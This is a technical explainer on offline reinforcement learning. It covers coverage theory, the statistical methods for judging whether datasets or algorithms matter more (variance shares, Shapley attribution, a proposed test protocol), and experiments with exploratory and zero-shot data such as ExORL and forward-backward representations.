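Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that good coverage and a function class containing the true value function are not enough for efficient offline reinforcement learning. The corresponding conditions are enough in ordinary supervised learning. They constructed a family of environments with S states and two actions, in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16. The function class contains only two functions, one of which gives the correct values for every policy. Any algorithm that does well in all of these environments needs a number of transitions that grows at least as fast as the cube root of S. Since S can be arbitrarily large, the data requirement has no upper limit.

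In a simplified version of the construction, a robot starts in front of two doors. The safe door gives a reward of 3/8. The other door leads to a random room from a reachable set, where the robot wins a prize of 1 with some probability and otherwise gets nothing. The building also has rooms that neither door leads to. A robot placed in one of those would win a different prize or nothing, and the dataset never records the size of that prize. The dataset covers all rooms equally, and the building is one of two types.

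| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the known prize from a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the other prize from an unreachable room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded room exits that lead to the known prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded room exits that lead to the other prize | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Recorded room exits that lead to nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

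The risky door is worth 1/4 in a type 1 building and 1/2 in a type 2 building, so the robot should take the safe door in the first and the risky door in the second. But the overall frequencies in the data are the same for both types. The dataset records which rooms the risky door led to separately from what happened in each room. A learner could combine these records if the same room appeared in both, but with enough rooms that hardly ever happens. The function class doesn't help either, because the other prize is worth just enough to give every room in a building the same value.

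An online learner would go through the risky door a few dozen times and count the prizes. An offline learner could count them too if the dataset contained only reachable rooms. The extra variety in the data, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, makes the problem hard. They also proved a version of the result in which real policies could have produced all the recorded transitions. In that version, the amount of data needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the length of the task.

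### Conditions that make learning possible

The usual way around this result is to make a stronger assumption about the function class, called Bellman completeness. It means that when the learner computes an update target from any function in the class, that target is also in the class. The error bound from Jiang and Xie relies on this assumption. In the example with the doors, a complete class would be enormous because it would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable rooms.

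Completeness is an awkward assumption because a larger neural network can violate it more badly than a smaller one. Without it, learning may fail even with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result in which a standard method of fitting value functions diverges despite infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter function class that contains the right answer. A different algorithm or function class could fix that failure.

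Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, introduced an algorithm, PRO-RL, that needs neither completeness nor all-policy coverage. It learns a value function and a weight for each state-action pair, which is how much more often the pair would occur under a good policy than it does in the data. It also penalises policies whose visits differ greatly from the data. If the data cover a good policy and the two function classes contain the right value function and the right weights, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities. The assumption about weights is strong. In the two-door example, the right weights would reveal which rooms are reachable, so a class guaranteed to contain them would again be enormous.

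Zhan and colleagues use a small example to show that the penalty is necessary. From the starting state, going left leads to a state with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a state with two unrecorded actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The best possible return is 1 either way, so without the penalty the algorithm can't distinguish the two directions, even with infinite data. It may go right and then have to guess which action to take, whereas the penalty makes it go left.

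Another solution is to keep the recorded episodes whole. In the example with the doors, a complete episode would connect the door, the room and the prize. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that whole episodes make efficient learning possible under all-policy coverage if every policy's value function is a weighted sum of d known features. Their learner skips over states where the choice of action makes little difference, so that ordinary regression can handle the task. This requires a record of what happened after each skipped state, which shuffled transitions don't contain. Anyone who publishes a dataset can therefore make it more useful, with little extra effort, by preserving the order of the steps.

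The number of episodes in their guarantee is proportional to C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε the acceptable loss. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, reduced this to C³H⁷d³/ε². If C, H and d are all 10 and ε is 1, the figure falls from 10¹⁵ to 10¹³ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Only the proof improved, not the learner or the data, so these figures are poor estimates of how much data a practitioner needs. In 2024 it was also an open question whether a computer could run the method in a reasonable time. *A Tutorial: An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) adds that nobody had shown whether single-policy coverage would be enough in this setting, although its author suspects that it would.

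Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved that single-policy coverage and Bellman completeness are not enough when the function class is only guaranteed to contain the optimal policy's value function. In their construction, the learner first presses one of two buttons, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities ½ and ½ + Δ. The better button leads to a place where the recorded action earns 1. The other leads to a place where the recorded action earns nothing, one unrecorded action earns 1 and another loses 2. Someone who knew the environment could earn 1 in either place, so both have the same optimal value. The learner can do so safely only in the place the better button leads to, but a large set of intermediate states prevents it from telling which button that is.

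The learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to find out from the payouts, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. Until then, it loses about half a point by guessing at random, even though the buttons' own payouts differ by only 0.01. The coefficient is at most 2, so poor coverage of the optimal policy does not explain the loss. Learners that have whole episodes also fail on a longer version of the construction.

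Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner has to both estimate values and choose a policy that is safe given the remaining uncertainty. Choosing such a policy becomes manageable if the best action is clearly better than the next best, or if a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Their analysis also gives the first guarantee for CQL that applies beyond small tables of values.

### Same data, different algorithms

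Coverage limits how well any algorithm can do, but algorithms could still differ within that limit. *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) provides the best theoretical support for the view that they differ little. The paper proposes a measure of "data diversity" that includes most earlier coverage measures as special cases. It describes how large a value function's errors can be on the states and actions a target policy visits, given its errors on the recorded data. Despite its name, it measures coverage, because it depends on a target policy.

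They used it to compare three families of algorithms. One searches all value functions consistent with the data for the most pessimistic, another adds a penalty for optimism during training, and a third draws a plausible value function at random, favoring low values. Earlier analysis had suggested that halving the error would take four times as many episodes with the search approach and eight times as many with the penalty approach. Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved the same bound for all three, up to constants and logarithms. But the three families share pessimism and assumptions about the function class, and algorithms with equal upper bounds can still perform differently.

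Algorithms that treat uncertainty differently can also need different amounts of coverage. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares two coverage requirements for methods that learn a model of the environment. One considers the worst model that fits the data, and the other averages over plausible models. The averaged requirement is never stricter, and some datasets meet it but fail the worst-case one. However, a guarantee based on averages usually offers less protection if the true environment is an unlikely one.

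Even two pessimistic rules can disagree. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the data leave two possible value functions for a choice between actions x and y:

| | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Possibility 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

One rule chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, which is x, since its worst case is 0.49 and y's is 0. The other rule, common in earlier theory, assumes the possibility with the lower best value and chooses the best action for it. The best values are 1 under possibility 1 and 0.51 under possibility 2, so this rule assumes possibility 2 and chooses y. If possibility 1 is true, y scores a full point less than x, whereas x scores only 0.02 less than y if possibility 2 is true.

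## What "matters more" means and how to test it

Coverage theory doesn't settle whether data or algorithms make the larger difference in practice, so researchers have to test this experimentally. They first have to decide what "matters more" means, because people use the phrase in at least three ways.

### Three meanings

A benchmark designer who says that data matters more than the algorithm might mean that scores vary more between datasets than between algorithms. A company with a fixed budget wants to know whether spending its next $10,000 on data or on the algorithm would improve the policy more. Someone reviewing a decade of research asks how much of the improvement came from each. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay on language models, makes a historical claim of this kind, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests one by combining seven model recipes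 with seven text corpora.

The answers can differ even when everyone looks at the same results. Here is an invented example, in which three algorithms each train on three datasets for the same task:

| | Random data | Replay data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 5 | 40 | 95 |
| Algorithm B | 15 | 60 | 90 |
| Algorithm C | 40 | 65 | 20 |

Across the whole table, the dataset accounts for about 45% of the variation in scores and the algorithm for about 3%, but other measures favor the dataset less. Suppose a company already has the replay data and uses algorithm A. Switching to C would add 25 points, and buying expert data would add 55. If the switch costs $5,000 and the data costs $200,000, the algorithm adds 5 points per $1,000 and the data about 0.3. If the field began with A on random data and now uses C on replay data, the usual way of dividing the 60-point improvement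 gives exactly half to the algorithm and half to the dataset.

### Crossed designs and variance shares

The table is an example of a crossed design, in which every algorithm trains on every dataset. Without crossing, the two effects can't be separated. If one paper reports 95 for A on expert data and another reports 40 for C on random data, the gap could come from either. A crossed design lets a researcher split each score into parts:

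score = mean + algorithm effect + dataset effect + interaction + noise

The mean of the nine scores is 47.8. An algorithm's effect is its own average minus that mean, which comes to −1.1 for A, +7.2 for B and −6.1 for C. In the same way, the dataset effects are −27.8 for random, +7.2 for replay and +20.6 for expert. The interaction is whatever these averages fail to predict. For C on expert data they predict about 62, but the score is 20, so the interaction is −42. (Noise is the variation between repeated runs, and here the scores are treated as exact.)

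To turn the effects into shares, square each one and add up the squares over all nine cells. The sums are 272 for the algorithm, 3,739 for the dataset and 4,244 for the interaction. They add up to the total squared deviation from the mean, 8,256, as they always do when the grid has no gaps. Dividing by the total gives the variance shares, which change a lot if one row or column is missing:

| Scores included | Algorithm | Dataset | Interaction |
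|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 3% | 45% | 51% |
| Without the random data | 28% | 6% | 66% |
| Without algorithm C | 1% | 96% | 2% |

Leaving out the random data makes the algorithm look more important than the dataset, because most of the spread between datasets came from that data. Leaving out algorithm C makes almost all the differences in score seem to depend on the data, because C was the only algorithm that did badly on expert data. The remaining scores are unchanged in both cases, so the verdict depends on which datasets and algorithms someone chose to include.

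Geneticists have had the same argument about genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (a reprint of a 1974 article), criticised attempts to divide human traits into a share due to each. He called such a division a "local analysis" because it describes one population in one range of environments, not how the causes work. A trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment does. Likewise, an algorithm share of 3% does not measure what an algorithm outside the table could achieve.

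Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total. In the invented table, the dataset "explains" 45% of the variance, but keeping only the expert data raises the variance from 917 across all nine scores to 1,172 across the remaining three.

When the interaction is large, the algorithm's own share understates how much the choice of algorithm matters. The best single algorithm, B, averages 55. Picking the best algorithm for each dataset raises the average to 66.7, a gain of almost 12 points, even though the algorithm share is only 3%. Lewontin compares this to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, you can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volumes of mortar and brick.

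For a leaderboard, the interaction is a source of error. *AI Cartography* (2026), an analysis of AI benchmarks, counts it as error when estimating how reliably an average score ranks models, and divides it by the number of benchmarks. Averaging over more datasets therefore makes the ranking steadier, but a user still can't tell from the average which algorithm suits their own data.

Results from real grids also depend on which methods and datasets they include. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models for predicting values in tables, using 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. Most of the variation in predictive scores came from the datasets. Adding five older methods increased the shares of variation due to the model and to the interaction between model and dataset in regression. The pretrained models were similar to one another, so part of the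 original result reflected which models were compared.

### Dividing up past progress

Interaction also makes it hard to divide credit for past progress. In the invented history, the field moves from A on random data, with a score of 5, to C on replay data, with a score of 65. If the data change first, A rises from 5 to 40, so the data get credit for 35 points and the algorithm for the remaining 25. If the algorithm changes first, the credits are reversed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, which here gives 30 points to each.

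Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to ImageNet, a standard test in which programs label photographs. They took published results for roughly a hundred models and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the computing power used in training, the number of training images, and the year, which stands in for better algorithms. Three factors can change in six orders, so they used the formula to predict the gain at each step in all six orders and averaged the results.

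| Progress between two models | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

In its summary of the study, the research group Epoch AI gives the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The shares changed little when Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with accuracy measured on a different scale.

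These figures have little bearing on how to construct a dataset, although they look like strong evidence against the importance of data. Data gets no credit in the top row because both models trained on the same number of images, so better data might still have helped. The formula also counts images but ignores their quality. If researchers in later years chose better images, the formula would attribute the improvement to the year, and therefore to algorithms.

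A crossed experiment avoids this problem because it tests combinations of old and new versions instead of inferring their effects from a trend. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an example from optimisation software, where researchers ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. Over about 20 years, computers had become about 20 times faster. Better algorithms had made solving about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers could do the same for offline learning by training algorithms from 2018 and 2026 on datasets from both years.

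### What can distort the comparison

The datasets in a benchmark often come from tasks of different difficulty. If every algorithm scores 90 on a walking robot and 10 on a simulated hand, the dataset share is 100%, but we learn nothing about data quality. The remedy is to compare datasets within a task, with the same simulator and goal, and to calculate the shares for each task separately.

Unequal tuning causes a similar problem on the algorithm side. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) note that in many papers, researchers choose an algorithm's settings by testing policies in the target environment, without stating how many tests they ran. Some also use a different range of settings for each task, which in effect makes each a different method. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for every setting.

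Their evaluation procedure shows how much testing is needed for tuning. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn from the fixed range and record each policy's scores over many test episodes. They then simulate a user who has eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. A selection rule uses the results so far to decide which policy to try next, and finally picks the one that looks best. Repeating the simulation 500 times gives a curve of expected performance against the number of test episodes.

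The budget can change which algorithm comes out ahead. In a comparison from *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), the preference between CRR and BREMEN, a method that learns a model of the environment, reversed once a user could test eight policies. A fair experiment gives every algorithm the same budget on every dataset and reports that budget. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 settings per combination of algorithm and dataset as a practical compromise.

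Dataset size often changes along with diversity, as it did in the scheduling and robot-demonstration experiments described earlier. To separate their effects, a researcher can draw subsets of equal size from one large pool and vary only the selection rule. Lei and colleagues did this with subsets of 256 examples. Choosing the examples with the highest rewards, or the highest estimated values, led to significantly worse policies than choosing at random. They suggest that selecting on a single criterion neglects the variety of states. Separate runs can then vary the size while keeping the selection rule the same.

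Averages over several problem sizes can hide a similar confusion. Van Remmerden and colleagues therefore reported coverage and trajectory quality separately for each size of scheduling problem, and added a measure of how dense the data are around each state.

Too few training runs make noise look like a real effect. Suppose each cell in the invented table comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same algorithm on the same dataset vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Noise alone would then contribute about 200 to the algorithm's sum of squares, 200 to the dataset's and 400 to the interaction's. The algorithm's sum was only 272, so the table would be weak evidence that the algorithms differ on average. With five runs per cell, noise would contribute about 40, 40 and 80.

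Repeated runs are also the only way to tell interaction from noise. The grid of language-model recipes and corpora had one run per cell, so its leftover variation could be either. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of how test settings change the ranking of models, reports both raw shares of variation and omega squared, which subtracts the amount noise is expected to add. Leftover variation also includes any interaction omitted from the statistical model, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found with a three-way term. In offline learning, this could happen if an algorithm worked well with replay data on one robot but not on another.

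More runs can't make up for a shortage of datasets. Fifty runs on three datasets give precise results for those three, but almost no basis for a claim about datasets in general. One option is a mixed-effects model, which treats the benchmarks as a sample from a wider population, though the sample still has to resemble the population the researcher cares about. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) uses such models to compare hyperparameter tuning methods.

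Scoring policies relative to their dataset's own average return, as Omi and colleagues do, can erase the dataset effect. Suppose the replay and expert datasets in the invented example have average returns of 50 and 95, on a scale where a random policy gets 0. Algorithm B's scores of 60 and 90 then become 1.2 and 0.95, so the expert data seem to produce the worse policy. The formula breaks down for random data because it divides by the difference between the data's average return and that of a random policy, which is close to zero. This convention works for testing whether an algorithm improves on its data. Comparing datasets requires the same two reference points for every score on a task, and researchers should also publish the raw returns.

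Even then, the choice of scale affects the interaction. If two algorithms score 10 and 20 on one dataset and 40 and 80 on another, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 40, which counts as interaction. But the second algorithm scores twice as much on both datasets, so the interaction disappears if the analysis uses the logarithms of the scores. A researcher should choose the scale beforehand and check whether the conclusion also holds on a different scale.

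The hardest problem is that changes in data and changes in algorithm have no common unit. Switching from random to expert data is a huge change, while switching between two pessimistic algorithms may be a tiny one. Lewontin makes the same point about environment and genes, arguing that an analysis that measures both by their effect on the outcome can't distinguish a weak cause from a strong one that hardly varied.

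The common unit could be money or the compute multiplier, which is the factor by which an improved recipe or corpus cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. In offline learning, the number of recorded transitions may be a better basis. If an old algorithm needs 400,000 transitions to score 60 and a new one needs 100,000, the new algorithm is worth a fourfold increase in data. But this measure can't account for coverage, since more of the same data would never help the robot in the corridor.

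Multipliers also depend on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute but may need far more to reach a hard one, which makes later algorithms look much better at the hard target. A fair comparison therefore includes several targets.

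### Environments with a known best policy

Synthetic environments avoid the difficulty of measuring coverage by building a known best policy into the task. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, use a random neural network's output as the correct action in every state. The reward depends on how close the learner's action is to the correct one. The researchers can change the number of state variables, the number of action variables or the complexity of the best policy while keeping everything else the same.

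They also control the quality of the data. At each step, their behaviour policy mixes the best action a\* with the action ã of an unrelated random network:

a = (1 − α)a\* + αã

The weight α is redrawn each time, between 0 and a chosen noise level. Pleiss and colleagues recorded 50,000 transitions at each noise level and trained behaviour cloning and IQL on them. The scores below measure agreement with the simplest optimal policy. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and always choosing the middle of the range scores about 0.75.

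| Maximum noise | Behaviour policy | Cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| 1.0 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |

On clean data the two algorithms perform equally well. On noisy data, cloning reproduces the noise, while IQL uses the rewards to do better than the policy it learned from. Across all five noise levels, the dataset accounts for about 86% of the variance in these averages, the algorithm for 5% and the interaction for 9%. With only the two noisiest datasets, the shares are 37%, 56% and 6%. So the reversal in the invented table also happens with measured scores, and someone with poor data has more to gain from a better algorithm than one would expect from the overall shares.

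When Pleiss and colleagues made the best policy much more complex, both algorithms scored about 0.80 even on perfect data. The researchers suspect that 50,000 transitions were too few. The environment can generate any amount of data of the same quality, so it would be easy to test this by adding more and, if that didn't help, to try a larger network.

The environments are less suitable for testing coverage. Pleiss and colleagues designed the movement between states to avoid bottlenecks, where missing data do the most damage. The learner also never has to accept a poor reward now for a better one later, since the best action in each state is the one that earns the most at that step. IQL's advantage therefore shows that it can pick out good actions, but not that it can stitch together parts of different episodes. A grid world with a corridor, small enough to solve exactly, would test both.

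Researchers can use a similar approach after training, when they have to choose between policies without trying them out. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested methods for choosing between value functions. They calculated the candidate value functions from altered copies of the true environment instead of training them, so they could control how wrong each one was and avoid the instability of training.

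### A test protocol

The following plan would test the claim for offline reinforcement learning at a manageable cost.

1. Write down the claim before training anything. State which meaning of "matters more" it uses, which tasks, datasets and algorithms it covers, and how large a difference would count.
2. Choose at least four tasks, including a small one with a known best policy and a bottleneck. More tasks are better if the claim is meant to be general.
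3. For each task, record 12 datasets by combining three levels of coverage, two of trajectory quality and two sizes. Some combinations may be impossible, such as very high quality with very wide coverage. Report the measured properties of every dataset instead of relying on its name.
4. Train six algorithms on every dataset. Include plain cloning, cloning of the best episodes, an online method with no protection against extrapolation error, and at least two pessimistic methods. Fix the range of settings for each.
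5. Try 25 settings per combination, select one using the same stated budget of test episodes, and retrain it with five new random seeds. With four tasks this makes 288 combinations and 8,640 policies, about a twentieth of the number that Omi and colleagues trained.
6. Score the final policy, not the best one seen during training, and use the same reference returns for all datasets in a task. Add a control run with wrong rewards to check that the algorithms use the rewards at all.
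7. Calculate the variance shares within each task, with noise removed. Repeat the calculation with each type of dataset and each algorithm left out in turn, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.
8. Record what each dataset cost to collect and what each algorithm cost to implement and tune. For the historical version of the claim, cross older algorithms and datasets with newer ones and calculate Shapley values.

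The claim about variation fails if the algorithm share exceeds the dataset share by more than the uncertainty, both in the full grid and in most of the reduced ones. If which share is larger depends on which datasets are left out, the claim holds only for a stated range. If the interaction is the largest share and the best algorithm changes from one dataset to another, the pairing of dataset and algorithm matters more than either alone, and general advice to put data first is wrong.

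The claim about budgets fails if, starting from typical data and a typical algorithm, the best change of algorithm within the budget improves performance more than the best change of data. The historical claim fails if new algorithms on old datasets account for more than half of the improvement, averaged over both orders. The claim about coverage fails if, at equal size and trajectory quality, datasets with wider coverage don't produce better policies for most of the algorithms.

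## Experiments that change how the data are collected

Most offline datasets, such as D4RL's "medium" and "medium-replay" data, come from an agent that was learning the same task researchers later test on. Yarats and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning and other simple methods often do very well on such data. They wanted to know what happens when the data come from a different task, or from no task at all.

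### The ExORL study

Their procedure, ExORL (Exploratory data for Offline RL), has three steps:

1. **Collect.** An agent acts in a simulator without any task reward, and the researchers save its transitions (s, a, s′).
2. **Relabel.** They choose a task and compute its reward for every saved transition. The same recordings of a two-legged walker can serve for standing, walking, running or flipping.
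3. **Learn.** An offline algorithm trains on the relabelled data, and the simulator comes back only for the final test.

Eight of the nine collection methods replace the missing task reward with an internal one. ICM, Disagreement and RND reward the agent for reaching states that a model predicts poorly. In RND, one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks with repeated visits. APT and Proto reward the agent for spreading out over many states, and DIAYN, SMM and APS reward it for learning a set of distinguishable skills. The ninth method chooses actions at random.

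Each data-collection method had a standard budget of a million steps. Yarats and colleagues then trained five learners (behaviour cloning, CRR, CQL, TD3+BC and plain TD3) with 10 random seeds each. Plain TD3 usually beat CRR, CQL and TD3+BC, the three learners designed for offline use. On the walker, a single dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, though running stayed further from the maximum score.

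The task-specific dataset recorded everything a TD3 agent did while learning to make the walker stand, and the exploratory dataset came from Proto. New TD3 policies were then trained for four tasks on one dataset or the other. Those trained on the exploratory data performed 106% better on average. Three of the four tasks were new to the agent that collected the task-specific data, so this average mainly shows how well the data carry over to other tasks and is weaker evidence about which data to collect for one known task. TD3+BC performed best on the task-specific data.

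Data collected for one task were harder to reuse for another when the tasks had less in common. Recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run forwards were little use for teaching it to run backwards, even when the collecting agent also earned a bonus for exploring. The same bonus did make recordings of the walker learning to stand more useful for teaching it to walk, probably because walking requires standing.

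A modest share of exploratory data gave most of the benefit. With a fixed dataset of a million transitions, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. On the original task, a relatively small share was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained on purely task-specific data. Returns on the walker generally grew as the dataset increased from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, but for running they began to level off before reaching the optimum.

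### Why staying near the data can hurt

If the corridor robot's data had come from exploration, they would have included some right turns, and ordinary Q-learning would have learned that right turns earn no reward. Exploratory data also contain many partial paths that a learner can stitch together. With such data, a penalty on actions outside the dataset prevents fewer errors but still has drawbacks.

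Suppose that in some state the recorded torques are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best torque is 1, and the estimated value rises by one point per unit of torque. TD3+BC maximises the estimated value minus the squared distance to the recorded action. (In practice it also rescales the value.) For a torque of a, the average of that quantity is

a − a² − 1/3

which is highest at a = 0.5, so the policy applies half the torque it should. If every recorded torque had been 0.9, as an expert's might be, the same calculation would give 1.4, which the motor's limit cuts to 1. The penalty costs nothing there, and it protects the policy from bad estimates for torques that nobody recorded.

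Yarats and colleagues hypothesize that TD3 leads because of reduced extrapolation and easier stitching. Their choice of settings may also contribute. They tuned the offline methods on task-specific data, collected from a TD3 agent learning to make the cheetah run. A weak enough penalty makes TD3+BC behave almost like TD3, so tuning on exploratory data might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows that a constraint tuned for narrow data can hurt performance on broad data, but not that constraints are useless there.

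Some other results also count against always preferring exploratory data. On the Jaco robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the exploration methods, because those methods drove the arm outside its workspace while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. Performance on Cheetah running stayed well below the optimum with every kind of exploratory data, probably because the exploration methods rarely reached high-reward states. The best collection method also depended on dataset size, with DIAYN ahead on small datasets and ICM on large ones. Yarats and colleagues say they don't consider their datasets better benchmarks, only different ones.

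### A similar experiment with one learner

At about the same time, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment on 14 simulated tasks. They compared seven ways of collecting data without a task, including random actions, with data from an agent that was learning the task itself. The learner was always a version of CRR. These are some of its scores with five million transitions, on a scale that ends at 1,000:

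| Task | Random actions | Best of seven collectors | Agent learning the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 978 | 986 |
| The same, with sparser rewards | 0 | 965 | 975 |
| Turn a spinner (hard) | 544 | 977 | 978 |
| Reach a target (hard) | 428 | 782 | 752 |
| Walker, stand | 298 | 627 | 993 |
| Walker, walk | 147 | 456 | 980 |

Outside the walker tasks, policies trained on exploratory data were about as good as those trained on task-specific data. The middle column overstates how well exploration works because it shows only the best collector for each task, chosen after the fact. Each method's results varied a lot between tasks, and averaged across tasks, random actions did almost as well as the curiosity-based methods.

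The walker results are hard to reconcile with ExORL, in which TD3 nearly solved standing and walking with a fifth as much data. CRR may be part of the reason, since both studies used ICM and RND as collectors and CRR also trailed TD3 in ExORL. But the two teams implemented their collectors differently, so the comparison is inconclusive. Lambert and colleagues call for work that separates the limits of CRR from the quality of the data.

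They also found that dataset size predicted performance considerably better than any statistic of the recorded rewards. Their datasets ranged from 2,000 to five million transitions, which made an effect of size unusually easy to detect. Collecting data with an agent that knew the task made little difference below about 100,000 transitions but helped a great deal above that. But when the researchers moved the goal after collection, even slightly, task-specific data could do worse than exploratory data.

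### Adding the missing state-action pairs

Exploration changes many properties of a dataset at once. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) isolated one of them by adding transitions until every state-action pair appeared at least once. They tested two learners, DQN and CQL, in six small environments. Their behaviour policies took the best action most of the time and a random one with probability ε.

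With a low ε, the data were nearly perfect demonstrations, yet DQN could not learn from them reliably. Its performance improved as ε rose, then fell again in some environments once the data contained too little good behaviour. Adding the missing pairs improved DQN substantially in all six environments. CQL gained almost nothing, because it already learned well from the narrow data. This fits the theory that a pessimistic learner needs coverage of only one good policy. The measured benefit of better coverage therefore depends on the algorithm used.

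Santos and colleagues also collected data with policies that ranged from optimal to deliberately bad. Both learners got worse as the data moved further from what an optimal policy would produce, even when the data included every state-action pair. The researchers suggest that such data stop value estimates from spreading from one state to the next.

A small example from the same study shows that the proportions in a dataset can matter even when nothing is missing. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the episode, while action B gives −10 and leads to state 2. In state 2, A gives −35 and B gives 30. The best policy is A in state 1 and B in state 2. But the learner's model is too simple to represent A's value separately in the two states. It has a single weight w, which sets A's value to w in state 1 and 1.25w in state 2.

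Choosing B in state 1 is worth 20, the cost of 10 plus the 30 that follows. The policy is right in both states only if w is above 20 and 1.25w is below 30, so w has to lie between 20 and 24. Nearly all the data consist of action A, and the fitted weight depends on how often it was recorded in each state:

| Share of A recorded in state 1 | Fitted weight w | States where the policy is right |
|---|---|---|
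| 40% | 10 | State 2 only |
| 50% | 22 | Both |
| 60% | 35 | State 1 only |
| 70% | 49 | Neither |

More data in the same proportions would not help. A model with a separate weight for each pair would give the right answer with any of these mixtures, so the error comes as much from the model as from the data.

### One dataset for every task

ExORL's datasets have been used mainly in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where the learner trains without rewards and must then produce a good policy for a task specified afterwards, without further training. For example, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests on ExORL's RND data, covering 16 tasks in four environments.

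The best-known method, forward-backward representations (FB), relies on separating where a policy goes from what the places are worth. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For any reward function r,

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

Suppose turning left leads to three expected visits to the kitchen and none to the hall, while turning right leads to one visit to the kitchen and five to the hall. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall 0, left is better, with a value of 3 against 1. If the hall is worth 1 and the kitchen 0, right is better, with a value of 5 against 0. FB approximates these expected visits, M, for a whole family of policies with the product of two neural networks' outputs. The data must cover what good policies would do for every task that might come up, which is more demanding than covering one task.

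*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared 11 zero-shot methods on 13 tasks, using recordings from RND, APS and Proto. Averaged over all the data, FB reached 81% of the score of a TD3 policy trained offline for the specific task, and 85% on the RND data. The main results held for all three kinds of recordings. Several methods learned no useful policy in a maze where FB did well, so the choice of algorithm still mattered even with good exploratory data. The data also limited performance, since even TD3 did poorly on Proto's recordings of a four-legged robot. The percentages don't show this limit because they are relative to TD3 on the same recordings.

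*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) reports raw scores, which make the dataset effect visible. It compares FB with two versions that add pessimism in the style of CQL, one applied to estimated values and the other to predicted visits. On full-size ExORL datasets, the scores across all tasks were:

| Data | FB | Pessimism about values | Pessimism about visits |
|---|---|---|---|
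| RND | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| DIAYN | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Random | 111 | 131 | 133 |

The dataset accounts for more than 99% of the variance in this table. But the three learners are similar, and all the datasets are large. When the researchers cut each dataset to 100,000 transitions, making the value estimates pessimistic raised the overall score from 99 to 148. The gain shrank as they increased the RND data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. FB's value estimates rose as the datasets became smaller or less varied, while the actual returns stayed low. This is direct evidence for the extrapolation error that Yarats and colleagues had suspected.

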